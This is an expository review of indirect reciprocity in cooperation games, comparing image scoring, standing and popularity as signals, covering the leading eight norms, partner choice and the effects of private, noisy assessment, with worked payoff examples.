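# Indirect reciprocity and popularity in resource-sharing games

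## The games and the three signals players use

Indirect reciprocity is a form of cooperation in which people help those who have helped others. The helper expects nothing back from the person helped, but third parties who saw or heard about the act may help the helper later. Biologists and economists use the idea to explain why humans help strangers they may never meet again, and computer scientists have begun to study it in populations of artificial agents. Much of this research uses simple games because the rules fix exactly what the giver gives up, what the recipient gains, and what each player knows about the others.

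Players can use three signals to decide whom to help: how much others have given, whether they had good reason when they refused, and how popular they are, meaning how much they have received or hold. These signals often agree, but when they don't, a donor who follows the wrong one may help people who give nothing.

### Three games

In a social dilemma, a group does better if its members cooperate, but each member does better by holding back. *Two ways to overcome the three social dilemmas of indirect reciprocity* mentions fare-dodging on public transport as an everyday example. A fare-dodger is a free rider, someone who benefits from other people's cooperation without cooperating.

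The donation game is one of the simplest social dilemmas. One player, the donor, can give another player, the recipient, a benefit b at a cost c to the donor, where b > c > 0. The recipient makes no decision. If the donor refuses, neither player gains or loses. A gift raises their combined payoff by b − c but leaves the donor worse off by c.

Suppose two players each take one turn as donor, with b = 3 and c = 1. If both help, each ends with 2, and if neither helps, each ends with 0. If only one helps, the helper ends with −1 and the other with 3. A player gets one point more by refusing, whatever the other does, but if both refuse for this reason, each gets 0 instead of the 2 they would have had by both helping.

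The public goods game extends the problem to a group. Each of n players either pays an amount c into a pot or keeps it. The experimenter multiplies the pot by a factor r and divides it equally among all n players, including those who paid nothing. If k players pay, the net gains are:

- for a player who pays: rkc/n − c
- for a player who does not: rkc/n

*Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* (Milinski, 2016) describes a typical case with four players, a stake of €1 and a pot that doubles. If all four pay, each gains €1. If three pay, each of them gains €0.50 and the free rider gains €1.50. A player who pays alone loses €0.50, and the other three gain €0.50 each. Players get back only 50 cents of each euro they put in, so paying always earns a player less than not paying. The same holds whenever the multiplier r is between 1 and the number of players n.

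A contributor in this game cannot choose who benefits. Knowing that one of the four players is a free rider does not help, because that player gets the same share of the pot as everyone else. For reputation to matter, researchers have to add a second move directed at individual players, such as a fine or a round of the donation game.

In a token-transfer game players deal with individuals from the start, and they can do harm as well as good. Skaggs, Richards and colleagues (2024), in *Fostering Collective Action in Complex Societies Using Community-Based Agents*, introduced the example that matters most for the study of popularity, the Junior High Game (JHG). In every round each player divides a stock of tokens among three uses:

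- Keeping a token helps to maintain the player's own popularity and shields the player against attack.
- Giving a token raises the recipient's popularity and does nothing for the giver's.
- Taking, or attacking, lowers the victim's popularity and raises the attacker's, unless the victim has kept enough to block it.

Tokens from popular players count for more, so popularity is both the goal of the game and a source of power in it. *Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Threats in Mixed-Motive Societies* (Kretchmer and Crandall, 2026) describes popularity as representing wealth and power. In its version of the game, every player starts with a popularity of 100.

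The JHG contains a donation game. A player who gives away a token forgoes the popularity it would have added if kept, and the recipient, however popular, gains more than that. Players who all give to one another therefore gain popularity together. But Kretchmer and Crandall identify attacking others and giving less than one receives as two faster ways to gain it.

### Who returns the help

In direct reciprocity, I help you because you helped me, which requires that we are likely to meet again. In indirect reciprocity, I help you because you helped others, and others will help me because I helped you. According to *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity*, direct reciprocity relies on an individual's memories of dealing with a particular person, while indirect reciprocity relies on the collective memory of a group.

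A simulation can rule out direct reciprocity by making repeat meetings rare. In *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, Nowak and Sigmund (1998) drew 125 pairs of donor and recipient at random from 100 players in each generation, so each player took part in 2.5 encounters on average. The chance that the same two players would meet again, or that a chain of gifts would lead back to the first donor, was negligible, so neither could explain any cooperation that survived.

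Paying help forward does not require reputation. Someone who has received help then helps a third person, perhaps out of gratitude. *Network Homophily and the Evolution of the Pay-It-Forward Reciprocity* gives the example of holding a door for the people behind. Free riders can accept help without passing it on. Horita, Takezawa and colleagues (2016), in *Transient nature of cooperation by pay-it-forward reciprocity*, note that in theory such giving cannot sustain itself, and it was short-lived in their large laboratory games of chained gifts. Some researchers call paying forward "upstream" indirect reciprocity and the reputation-based kind "downstream". More commonly, indirect reciprocity means only the downstream kind.

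### Strategies, norms and stability

A strategy is a player's rule for when to help. Two simple strategies, always helping and never helping, ignore the recipient. A discriminator helps only recipients with a good reputation. Nowak and Sigmund described a family of strategies in which each strategy has a number k. A player helps if and only if the recipient's score is at least k, so a very low k means helping everyone and a very high k means helping no one.

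A reputation is a judgement of a player based on how that player has treated others. Observers form this judgement using a shared rule, called the social norm, that takes into account an action and its context. A first-order norm considers only what the donor did. A second-order norm also considers the recipient's reputation, and a third-order norm adds the donor's previous reputation. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) also counts the rule for acting as part of the norm. Separating the rule for judging from the rule for acting is useful because a player can accept that someone has a bad reputation and still decide to help them.

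In evolutionary models, players who earn more have more offspring or are imitated more often, so their strategies spread. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if a few players using a different one cannot displace it. Glynatsi and colleagues apply a strict version of this test, in which a vanishingly small minority using a different strategy must earn less than the majority.

Without reputations, always helping fails this test because a lone free rider among unconditional helpers receives b as often as anyone and never loses c. Never helping passes, since a lone helper among free riders loses c and gets nothing back. It is harder to find a strategy that both produces cooperation and passes the test.

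### Image, standing and popularity

Image measures how much a player has given. Under image scoring, the rule that Nowak and Sigmund used, every player starts at 0, gains a point for each act of help and loses a point for each refusal, whoever the recipient is. The recipient's score does not change.

Standing depends on whether a player's refusals were justified. Players start in good standing and lose it if they refuse to help a recipient in good standing. Refusing a recipient in bad standing does not lower a player's standing. In the versions that Glynatsi and colleagues set out, a player in bad standing can regain good standing by helping someone in good standing.

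Popularity is how much a player has received or accumulated, by whatever means. It is not strictly a reputation, because it involves no judgement of how the player treated others.

A short history of play shows how much the three signals can differ. Ada, Ben and Cora play the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, and are paired at random. The table gives running totals in the order Ada, Ben, Cora.

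| Encounter | Image scores | In bad standing | Benefits received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ada helps Ben | 1, 0, 0 | nobody | 0, 3, 0 |
| 2. Ada helps Cora | 2, 0, 0 | nobody | 0, 3, 3 |
| 3. Cora helps Ben | 2, 0, 1 | nobody | 0, 6, 3 |
| 4. Ben refuses Ada | 2, −1, 1 | Ben | 0, 6, 3 |
| 5. Cora refuses Ben | 2, −1, 0 | Ben | 0, 6, 3 |
| 6. Cora refuses Ben again | 2, −1, −1 | Ben | 0, 6, 3 |

Ada gave to both others and received nothing, while Ben received from both and gave nothing. Cora refused only Ben, and only after he had refused Ada. After subtracting what each player lost by giving, Ada holds −2, Ben 6 and Cora 2, so Ben is the most popular whether one counts receipts or holdings.

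Suppose a fourth player, Dan, has watched all six encounters and has one gift to make. If he helps anyone whose image score is at least 0, he will help Ada and refuse Ben and Cora, who both score −1. The score does not distinguish Ben, the free rider, from Cora, who stopped giving to him. Roberts (2015) describes this dilemma in *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*. Players who withhold help from low scorers damage their own reputation, but giving to defectors erodes cooperation. If Dan goes by standing instead, Cora deserves help as much as Ada does, and if he goes by popularity, he gives to Ben.

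It may seem odd that anyone would choose Ben, since he has never given anything back and his wealth does not make him a better partner in the donation game. In the JHG his wealth could make him a better partner, because tokens from a popular player count for more, but only if he gave some in return.

Still, popular players are not always free riders. *Modeling Human Behavior in a Strategic Network Game with Complex Group Dynamics* (Skaggs and Crandall, 2025) explains the JHG with an example game in which two players who give to each other both become more popular, while a player who gives more than they get back becomes less popular, as Ada would. Where people return help to those who give it, the popular players will tend to be the generous ones. Players can also become popular through theft, so it is not possible to tell from popularity alone how a player gained it.

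Standing settles Cora's case but not every case. Suppose Ada had helped Ben again after he refused her. Image scoring would give her another point. Two of the second-order norms that Glynatsi and colleagues list would give different results. Under Simple Standing, a good player who helps a bad one stays good, but under Stern Judging she becomes bad. *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity* (2016) compares several leading norms and finds that they agree when the recipient has a good image, where helping earns a good image and refusing earns a bad one. They differ on how a player should treat recipients with a bad image, such as Ben.

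### Refusal, punishment and theft

Dan could do more than refuse Ben if the game allows costly punishment or theft. Costly punishment means paying to reduce another player's payoff without gaining from it directly. In an example from Milinski, the punisher pays €1 and the target loses €3, so together they lose €4. Theft means taking from another player for one's own gain. In the JHG, attacking a player who keeps no tokens is theft in this sense, because the victim's popularity falls and the attacker's rises.

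Punishing a free rider may benefit the whole group, but the punisher bears the burden alone, so each player would rather leave it to someone else. Theft, by contrast, can benefit the player who commits it. Skaggs and Crandall observe that attacking is the fastest way to gain popularity in the JHG when the other players neither keep tokens nor retaliate.

In the JHG, players use the same kind of joint attack both to punish those who have broken a norm and to exploit the weak. The attackers profit in either case if the attack succeeds, so it is hard for an onlooker to tell a punisher from a thief by the move alone.

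Refusing help is different from costly punishment and from theft. Cora saved a point each time she refused to help Ben. Glynatsi and colleagues call this kind of refusal "justified punishment", but they treat costly punishment as a separate, additional action.

### Who sees the signal

Dan's choice was easy to describe because he had seen every encounter. Much of the theory starts by assuming public assessment, in which everyone holds the same opinion of each player. Under private assessment, each observer forms their own opinion, so opinions can differ. If Dan had missed the fourth encounter, in which Ben refused Ada, he would think Ben was still in good standing. He would then conclude that Cora had lost her own good standing by twice refusing a good player.

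Milinski points out that to judge whether a refusal was justified, an observer may have to trace a series of earlier refusals, and one missing record can make the judgment impossible. A few gaps affect an image score less, because it sums up many encounters. Players can follow popularity without knowing any history, so it is easy to use even where it is a poor guide.

Settings also differ in what players can see. Nax, Perc and colleagues (2015), in *Stability of cooperation under image scoring in group interactions*, note that in many real dilemmas people learn how a group behaved but not what each member did. In the JHG, Skaggs and colleagues let every player see everyone's popularity and a running measure of how much each player has raised or lowered each other player's popularity. Players see only the tokens they allocate or receive. They can therefore rank the others by popularity directly,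 but they have to infer from the running measure who has been generous, and they have even less information for judging whether an attack was justified.

Even in the simplest model, with pairs of players and image scores, Nowak and Sigmund found that cooperation requires the probability that a donor knows the recipient's score to exceed c/b. The question for both theory and experiments, with people and artificial agents, is therefore which signal makes giving benefit the donor, and who has to see it.

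## Why helping the helpful can pay: theory for pairs

A donor who helps a stranger loses c immediately. The donor gains overall only if the gift later brings more than c in extra help, which depends on how many other players know about the gift and act on it. Nowak and Sigmund built their 1998 model to find out when the return is large enough.

### The 1998 model

In their simulations, a player's threshold k, the lowest recipient score at which the player will help, ranges from −5 (always helping) to 6 (never helping). Helping lowers the donor's payoff by 0.1 and raises the recipient's by 1. Offspring inherit the strategy but not the score.

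In one run that began with a random mix of strategies, the strategy k = 0 had displaced all others after 166 generations. Players with this strategy help newcomers, who have a score of 0, but refuse anyone whose refusals outnumber their gifts.

Everyone knew every score in that run. Nowak and Sigmund then let only the recipient and about ten randomly chosen onlookers see each encounter, and let a few offspring take up a random strategy. Cooperative strategies (k of 0 or less) made up 90% of the population on average when there were 20 players, 47% when there were 50, and 18% when there were 100. Players had the same number of encounters in all three cases, but in a larger population a smaller share of players had seen any given act.

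### How widely reputations must be known

*Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) gives a short derivation of how much players need to know about each other. Players are either defectors, who never help, or discriminators, who help unless they know that the other player is a defector. A discriminator knows another player's reputation with probability q. When two players meet, each has one chance to help the other. The table gives the row player's payoff.

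| | Meets a discriminator | Meets a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminator | b − c | −c(1 − q) |
| Defector | b(1 − q) | 0 |

Two discriminators always help each other, so each gains b and loses c. A discriminator who meets a defector fails to recognise him with probability 1 − q. In that case, the discriminator loses c and gets nothing back, while the defector gains b.

Suppose now that almost everyone is a discriminator. Nearly all meetings are then with discriminators, so a resident earns b − c per meeting and a rare defector earns b(1 − q). The defector does worse if

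b − c > b(1 − q).

Taking b from both sides leaves −c > −bq, which is the same as bq > c, or

**q > c/b.**

In the condition bq > c, bq is the help a defector loses because others know his reputation, and c is the cost he saves by never giving. If b = 4 and c = 2, a resident earns 2 and a defector earns 4(1 − q), so the resident does better only if q is above one half. The defector earns 1 and dies out when discriminators know three quarters of reputations, but he earns 3 and spreads when they know only a quarter.

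Nowak and Sigmund point out that the condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule in biology, under which natural selection favours helping relatives if the degree of relatedness exceeds c/b. Here the probability of knowing someone's reputation replaces relatedness.

The condition protects discriminators once they are common, but it does not explain how they become common. A lone discriminator among defectors loses c(1 − q) per meeting while the defectors earn 0, so a population of defectors is stable too unless q is exactly 1. If a fraction x of the population are discriminators, the payoffs in the table imply that they do better than defectors only when

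x > c(1 − q) / [q(b − c)].

With b = 4, c = 2 and q = 3/4, discriminators need to make up more than a third of the population before selection favours them.

The derivation assumes that discriminators never fail to help when they mean to, never mistake each other for defectors, and trust strangers by default. Nowak and Sigmund give a reason for the last assumption. They let discriminators differ in how likely they are to help someone whose reputation they do not know, and found that the more trusting ones do better once discriminators make up more than c/b of the population. They compare helping a stranger to an entrance fee, because it lowers the donor's payoff by c but gives the donor a good reputation from the start.

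If players trust strangers, a defector with no record can collect help until someone sees him refuse to give it. Lives therefore have to be long enough for reputations to form. In the 1998 analysis, where a player is equally likely to be donor or recipient in each round, the average number of rounds in a lifetime must exceed (bq + c)/(bq − c). With b = 4 and c = 2, the threshold is 3 rounds if discriminators know every reputation (q = 1) and 5 if they know three quarters of them (q = 0.75). It grows without limit as q falls towards one half.

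### The flaw in image scoring

Nowak's table charges a discriminator nothing for refusing a defector. Under image scoring, though, every refusal lowers the refuser's own score.

In a simple version of the game, everyone knows everyone's reputation, which is good if the player helped the last time they could and bad if they refused. Each player gives once and receives once per round. Ada, a discriminator, must decide whether to help Ben, a known defector, when b = 4 and c = 2.

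1. If Ada refuses, she saves 2 but has a bad reputation in the next round. If the donor she meets then is a discriminator, she loses a gift worth 4.
2. If she helps, she pays 2 and keeps her good reputation. It makes no difference to her score that Ben is a defector.
3. So if more than half of the donors are discriminators, and another round is certain, Ada does better to help Ben.

The calculation is the same if the recipient is a helpful player instead of Ben. Under image scoring, helping good players is worthwhile only when helping bad players is just as worthwhile.

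Nowak and Sigmund's payoff formulas give the same result over a whole lifetime. Suppose each round has a 90% chance of being followed by another, so players live for ten rounds on average, and 70% of players are discriminators, 20% are defectors and 10% help everyone. With b = 4 and c = 2, defectors earn 6.8 in a lifetime, discriminators about 9.5 and unconditional helpers 12. Discriminators earn less than unconditional helpers because a discriminator who refuses a defector loses her good reputation, and other discriminators then refuse her and lose theirs too.

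Once defectors die out in this example, everyone helps, so discriminators and unconditional helpers earn the same and their shares change only by chance. If discriminators then drift below about 56% of the population, a defector who appears will earn more than anyone else, and defection will spread.

Simulations with mutation repeatedly went through this cycle. Discriminating strategies such as k = 0 gave way to indiscriminate ones such as k = −4, defectors took over, and discriminators eventually came back. Nowak and Sigmund found that cooperation lasted much longer when they left out players who help everyone.

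Frequent invasions by defectors can protect cooperation. If every life has the same fixed number of rounds, discriminators can refuse defectors in the last round without losing later help, since nobody will use their score again. An invasion may then fail and leave discriminators more common than before. If invasions are rare, the share of discriminators has time to drift low enough for the next one to succeed.

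### Standing as the repair

Leimar and Hammerstein (2001) objected that a player who wants to receive help should care about their own score and has no reason to care about the recipient's. As Milinski recounts, they found that standing did better than image scoring in a model with a more complex population structure.

Part of their case depends on how they kept score. Roberts argues that when scores add up over a lifetime but donors' thresholds stay fixed, a player can build up a high score and then stop helping for a while. A player can't do this if the score reflects only the last move. The main objection still holds under last-move scoring, however, because Ada's choice above involves only the last move and she still does better to help Ben.

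Players also could not sustain cooperation by looking after only their own scores. When Nowak and Sigmund simulated strategies that ignored the recipient's score, donors helped in fewer than 0.1% of encounters. Cooperation requires some players to refuse to help defectors, but under image scoring each player would rather leave that to others.

Panchanathan and Boyd (2003) added mistakes to the model. Without mistakes, nobody in a population of discriminators has a bad score, so discriminators never refuse anyone. If players sometimes fail to help when they mean to, some players always have bad scores, and discriminators damage their own reputations by refusing to help them. Unconditional helpers avoid this loss, so selection favours them over discriminators, whose decline no longer depends on chance. Panchanathan and Boyd concluded that image scoring is not evolutionarily stable with such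 errors, while standing can be.

The economist Robert Sugden had proposed standing in 1986 for a game that works like mutual insurance. In each round, one randomly chosen player needs help and all the others can contribute. If Ada goes by standing when she meets Ben, she saves 2 by refusing him and keeps her good reputation. Under this rule, discriminators earn more than unconditional helpers whenever a player is in bad standing, because both receive the same help but only unconditional helpers give to defectors.

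Standing requires more information than image scoring because an observer has to know whom the donor refused, not just that the donor refused. Gaudeul, Keser and Müller (2019), in *The Evolution of Morals under Indirect Reciprocity*, report some consensus among theorists that this extra information is necessary and sufficient for cooperation to evolve. They cite Berger (2011) as an exception, which showed that cooperation can evolve without it under a more tolerant scoring rule.

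Gaudeul and colleagues' own model supports the consensus but complicates the idea that standing replaces image scoring. Players see what the recipient did last time and what the recipient's partner had done before that, which makes four possible histories and 16 strategies for responding to them. Gaudeul and colleagues allowed for errors and found only two stable cooperative outcomes. When the giver loses little relative to what the recipient gains, the population is a mixture of players who help everyone and players who refuse only someone who has refused a helper. When the giver loses more, the mixture also includes two other strategies, one of which is to refuse anyone who refused last time. Players who follow that strategy use no more information than an image scorer, but they survive only alongside others who use more.

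### First-, second- and third-order norms

We can write a norm as a list of verdicts, one for each situation an observer might see. If reputations are either good or bad, a first-order norm has two entries, one for helping and one for refusing. Each entry can be good or bad, so there are four first-order norms. One of them is the two-valued version of image scoring, in which helping is good and refusing is bad.

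A second-order norm has separate entries for good and bad recipients, which makes four entries and 16 possible norms. Under one of these, Stern Judging, a player earns a good reputation by helping the good or refusing the bad, and a bad reputation by doing the opposite (Pacheco, Santos and Chalub, 2006, *Stern-Judging*).

A third-order norm also depends on the donor's own earlier reputation, which gives eight entries and 256 possible norms. *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity* proposes the Staying norm, under which a donor who meets a bad recipient keeps their earlier reputation. An observer who does not know that reputation cannot apply this rule.

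Players also need a strategy. If it can depend on both players' reputations, it must specify whether to help or refuse in each of four situations, so there are 16 possible strategies. Combining these with the 256 norms gives 4,096 pairs.

### The leading eight

In work published in 2004 and 2006, Ohtsuki and Iwasa searched all 4,096 pairs for those that produce a high level of cooperation and that no other strategy can invade, even when players occasionally make mistakes. They assumed public assessment. The eight pairs they found became known as the leading eight.

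All eight share the entries given in the table below. "Free" means that the verdict can be either good or bad.

| Donor | Recipient | Verdict if donor helps | Verdict if donor refuses | What the donor does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Good | Bad | Helps |
| Good | Bad | Free | Good | Refuses |
| Bad | Good | Good | Bad | Helps |
| Bad | Bad | Free | Free | Depends on the two free verdicts |

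Five verdicts are fixed, and each closes off a way for cooperation to fail:

- **A good player who helps a good one stays good.** Otherwise players would lose their reputations by cooperating, and soon nobody would deserve help.
- **A good player who refuses a good one becomes bad.** Otherwise free riders could keep both their reputations and their money. With b = 4 and c = 2, the refusal saves 2, but it costs 4 if the next donor refuses in return.
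- **A good player who refuses a bad one stays good.** This makes it safe to withhold help from free riders.
- **A bad player who helps a good one becomes good.** Someone who failed to help by mistake can make up for it with one gift. Without this entry, players who made mistakes would stay bad and cooperation would gradually disappear.
- **A bad player who refuses a good one stays bad.** Otherwise a free rider could recover a good reputation without paying for it.

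The two-valued version of image scoring fails only the third of these five requirements, because it gives a bad reputation to a good player who refuses to help a bad one.

The other three verdicts matter less while reputations are public. A good player who refuses a bad one already saves c and stays good, so helping could not leave that player better off, whichever verdict it earned. Two bad players rarely meet in a population where almost everyone is good, so the verdicts on their encounters have little effect on payoffs. Three free entries with two possible values each give the eight norms:

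| Norm | Good helps bad | Bad helps bad | Bad refuses bad | What a bad donor does to a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, Standing | Good | Good | Bad | Helps |
| L2, Consistent Standing | Bad | Good | Bad | Helps |
| L3, Simple Standing | Good | Good | Good | Refuses |
| L4 | Good | Bad | Good | Refuses |
| L5 | Bad | Good | Good | Refuses |
| L6, Stern Judging | Bad | Bad | Good | Refuses |
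| L7, Staying | Good | Bad | Bad | Refuses |
| L8, Judging | Bad | Bad | Bad | Refuses |

The last column follows from the two before it. A bad donor helps a bad recipient only if helping would restore the donor's good reputation and refusing would not. Otherwise, the donor gains nothing by giving up c. Simple Standing and Stern Judging are second-order norms because their verdicts don't depend on the donor's earlier reputation. The other six are third-order.

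Ohtsuki and Iwasa's test starts from a population that already shares a norm, so it cannot explain why one of the eight norms would arise instead of another. Pacheco and colleagues addressed that problem with a model of multilevel selection, in which groups compete as well as the individuals within them, and Stern Judging emerged. They attribute its success to its simplicity, since it leaves no case ambiguous and lets a player who has lost a good reputation quickly regain it. But the result depends on selection between groups, which most models in this field leave out.

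### Letting donors choose whom to help

In all of these models, donors meet recipients at random and can only help or refuse. Roberts (2015) let donors look for a recipient instead. Ada can then give to someone else, so she no longer has to either waste a gift on Ben or damage her reputation by refusing him.

Roberts simulated 10,000 players in groups of 100, with b = 2 and c = 1. A player's score was 1 if they had helped the last time they were a donor, −1 if they had refused, and 0 if they had not yet been a donor. Donors drew group members at random until they found one with a positive score. If they found none after searching roughly the whole group, they took the last person drawn and helped or refused according to their usual threshold. The program assigned recipients to players who never help, since they had no use for a choice.

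The table gives the percentage of encounters in which donors helped, averaged over 10,000 generations.

| Rule for reputations | Recipient assigned at random | Donor chooses recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | 52% | 96% |
| Standing | 85% | 96% |

With random assignment, standing works much better than image scoring, as defenders of standing argued. When donors can choose, the difference disappears, so they no longer need to know whether a past refusal was justified.

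Recipients' scores explain the change. With image scoring and random assignment, their average score was −0.13, so players who had just refused received help about as often as players who had just given. With choice, the average was 0.92. Donors could earn a good score by giving to helpful players, and free riders received very little.

Roberts relates this result to the condition q > c/b. The condition is easier to meet when donors can choose their recipients, because they can give to the players whose records they know best instead of depending on how well known the average player is.

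Cooperation was just as high on average when every player began as an unconditional defector and mutation had to supply the first helpers. Direct reciprocity cannot explain the result, because cooperation was still 96% when Roberts cut the number of encounters to a fiftieth, so that each player gave and received only about once in a lifetime.

Smaller groups gave donors less choice. Cooperation was 95% in groups of ten but 71% in groups of four, where defectors again invaded from time to time.

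Roberts assumed in these runs that donors would search. When he let the habit of choosing evolve along with the threshold for helping, about half of the players became choosy, and cooperation averaged 88%. He also tested what happened when each rejected candidate reduced the donor's chance of completing an encounter. Cooperation fell to 80% when each rejection halved that chance, and to 72% when each rejection cut it to a tenth. Even then, more than a third of players were choosy. Choice therefore has a weaker effect when the habit has to evolve and searching is penalized, but it still sustains much more cooperation than image scoring with random partners.

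### What the models leave out

A stability proof can rule out a norm, such as image scoring when there are errors and recipients are assigned. Experiments are needed to show whether people follow any of the remaining norms.

Most of the models also assume a population so large that two players almost never meet twice. This simplifies the mathematics, but many real groups are small, such as a village or a few states negotiating over trade. Phelps (2016), in *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Dynamics of Cooperation in Small Groups*, modelled groups in which players could use either direct or indirect reciprocity. In groups of intermediate size, the two coexisted. A player in such a group may help someone to get help back from that same person, and has less reason to build a reputation if most others do the same.

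The probability q also simplifies by treating every act as equally likely to become known. Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak (2015), in *Reputation Effects in Public and Private Interactions*, distinguish encounters that others will probably see from those they probably will not. A player can then be generous in public and refuse in private, a strategy that no single value of q can represent.

The leading eight depend on the even stronger assumption that everyone shares the same opinion of each player. Nowak wrote in 2006 that nobody had yet exactly analyzed the realistic case, in which reputations come in degrees and people with different information disagree about the same person.

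## What errors and disagreement do to reputations

When everyone shares one opinion of each player, a mistake does limited harm. If an observer reports Ben's gift as a refusal, the whole group thinks Ben is bad until he gives again. Under private assessment, the same mistake leaves one observer with an opinion of Ben that nobody else holds, and that observer will judge other players' later acts differently.

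### How one mistake spreads

Suppose Ada, Ben, Cora and Dan all start with good reputations, watch every encounter and follow Stern Judging (help the good, refuse the bad). Dan makes one mistake, in the first encounter.

| Encounter | Dan's verdict on the donor | Everyone else's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ben helps Cora, but Dan sees a refusal | Ben is bad | Ben is good |
| 2. Ada helps Ben | Ada is bad | Ada is good |
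| 3. Dan refuses Ada | Dan is good | Dan is bad |
| 4. Cora refuses Dan | Cora is bad | Cora is good |

Dan now thinks badly of the other three, and they think badly of him, although all four have followed the norm. The split will last until someone makes another mistake, because in Dan's eyes Ada helps a bad player whenever she helps Ben and refuses a good one whenever she refuses Dan.

Dan marked Ada down in the second encounter because Stern Judging forbids helping the bad. Consistent Standing, L5 and Judging forbid it too. Under the other four of the leading eight norms, Ada would have kept her good reputation. But if Dan had refused to help Ben, the others would have marked Dan down under any of the eight norms, because they think Ben is good.

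The norms differ more in how well players recover a good reputation. Consistent Standing can produce the same split as Stern Judging, but under it a bad player earns a good reputation by helping another bad player, so Dan would think well of Ada again the next time she helped Ben. Under Standing and Simple Standing, every gift earns a good reputation, whatever the observer thinks of the recipient.

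### The leading eight with private information

Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, studied what happens after a single disagreement if no more errors occur. Under some of the leading eight norms, the population always returns to a state in which everyone is considered good. Under others, it can get stuck with players who think badly of each other. Populations using Stern Judging or Judging were the least likely to recover and took the longest to do so.

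They then simulated continuing errors in populations of 90. A third of the players followed one of the eight norms, a third always helped and a third never helped. Each onlooker had a 90% chance of seeing an encounter and a 5% chance of misreading it. Players who followed Stern Judging ended up with random opinions of everyone, and players who followed Judging thought everyone was bad.

Under norms L3 to L6, players thought well of free riders 31% to 50% of the time. These norms give a good reputation to a bad player who refuses another bad player, so free riders can improve their reputations by refusing each other.

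To see which norms would survive, Hilbe and colleagues simulated 50 players who could copy more successful strategies, with b/c = 5. In each simulation, players could follow the one norm being tested, always help, or never help. They used L3 to L6 less than 1% of the time. They used Standing 30% of the time and Staying 24%, but players who always helped displaced those who followed these norms, and players who never helped then displaced the helpers. Players used Judging half the time but did not cooperate. Only Consistent Standing, which players used 89% of the time, competed well with both always helping and never helping.

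Even with Consistent Standing, the average cooperation rate rarely exceeded 65%. Players who followed it recovered from mistakes so slowly that new ones accumulated. When the error rate exceeded 5%, these players helped each other less than 70% of the time, even if everyone saw every encounter.

Perret, Krellner and Han (2021), in *The evolution of moral rules in a model of indirect reciprocity*, tested every rule in their model of private assessment. They found that no rule was evolutionarily stable when people made errors, although many were stable without errors.

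### Why players need to agree

In *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization*, Murase and Hilbe (2024) attribute these failures to the degree to which players' opinions agree. Their argument is easiest to follow under Simple Standing.

Ada is deciding whether to help Ben while Cora looks on. If Ada helps, Cora will think well of her. Refusing saves her c, but if Cora thinks Ben is good, Ada loses both her good reputation with Cora and a future gift worth b.

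Ada does not know what Cora thinks of Ben. Let s be the chance that Cora thinks Ben is good when Ada thinks so too, and let t be the chance that Cora thinks Ben is good when Ada thinks he is bad. Leaving aside errors in judging Ada herself, she gains by helping players she thinks are good if bs > c. She gains by refusing players she thinks are bad if bt < c. Both hold only if

**t < c/b < s.**

If opinions are independent, Ada can learn nothing about Cora's opinion from her own. Then s = t, and no values of b and c satisfy the condition.

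Murase and Hilbe prove that no cooperative norm is evolutionarily stable when a single, randomly chosen player observes each encounter, which makes players' opinions independent. The help a player receives then depends on how often she gives, not on whom she gives to. This relationship is linear, so her payoff is highest when she either always helps or never does.

Opinions agree more when everyone watches every encounter, but under Simple Standing with rare errors, s is close to 1 and t is still about one half. Roughly half of all bad opinions are one observer's own misreading, and nearly everyone shares the rest. With b = 3 and c = 1, Ada saves 1 by refusing someone she thinks is bad, but half the time she loses 3. She does better by helping everyone, which allows free riding.

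Simple Standing is therefore stable only if b is less than about twice c, which matches earlier results by Fujimoto and Ohtsuki. Making errors rarer does not raise this limit, because isolated and shared bad opinions become rarer together. Hilbe and colleagues' b/c ratio of 5 is far above the limit.

The proof assumes that no more than two strategies are present at once, so its conclusion might not hold when there are more. In *Tolerant indirect reciprocity can boost social welfare through solidarity with unconditional cooperators*, Okada, Sasaki and Nakai (2017) found that discriminators and unconditional helpers could coexist stably under private assessment. Murase and Hilbe say it is unknown whether such mixtures could withstand a wider range of strategies.

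### Graded scores and repeated observations

One remedy is to base each reputation on more than one observation. In *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023) kept the leading eight norms but had each observer score every player from −5 to 5. Observers add a point when an act is good under the norm and subtract one when it is bad. They count a player as good if the score is at least 0.

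Suppose Dan has given Ben a score of 3 and then mistakes Ben's gift for a refusal. The score falls to 2, but Dan still thinks Ben is good and approves when Ada helps Ben.

Schmid and colleagues repeated the 2018 simulations with these scores. The table compares how often players used each norm when they could also choose to always help or never help.

| Norm | Verdict if bad refuses bad | Good-or-bad opinions | Scores from −5 to 5 |
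|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | Bad | 30% | Over 80% |
| Consistent Standing | Bad | 89% | Over 80% |
| Staying | Bad | 24% | Over 80% |
| Judging | Bad | 50% | Almost 70% |
| L3 to L6 | Good | Under 1% | Still low |

Cooperation rose to almost 90% under Standing, Consistent Standing and Staying, and stayed above 80% when observers misread one act in ten. Judging, which had produced no cooperation before, now produced some.

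All four successful norms assign a bad reputation to a bad player who refuses to help another bad player. This rule is optional among the leading eight, but Schmid and colleagues conclude that it is an additional requirement when assessments are private and noisy.

But graded scores also protect players who stop helping. A player with a score of 5 has to refuse six good recipients before an observer who sees every refusal correctly considers that player bad. Cooperation was highest with an intermediate number of grades. Moving from two grades to three reduced the use of Consistent Standing from 89% to 46%.

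In Schmid and colleagues' simulations, players still saw 90% of encounters, so they formed their opinions from much the same evidence. If each encounter had only one observer, Murase and Hilbe's proof would also apply to graded scores. The simulations also tested each norm only against always helping and never helping, which is a weaker test than evolutionary stability.

Averaging several observations has similar strengths and limits. If an observer misreads 5% of acts and goes by the majority of a player's last three, she misjudges someone who always helps in only about 0.7% of cases. But she needs to see two refusals before she notices that a helper has become a free rider. Greater accuracy also doesn't guarantee agreement. Among players who always help, every bad opinion is a mistake, and if observers err independently, Ada still cannot tell what Cora thinks of Ben.

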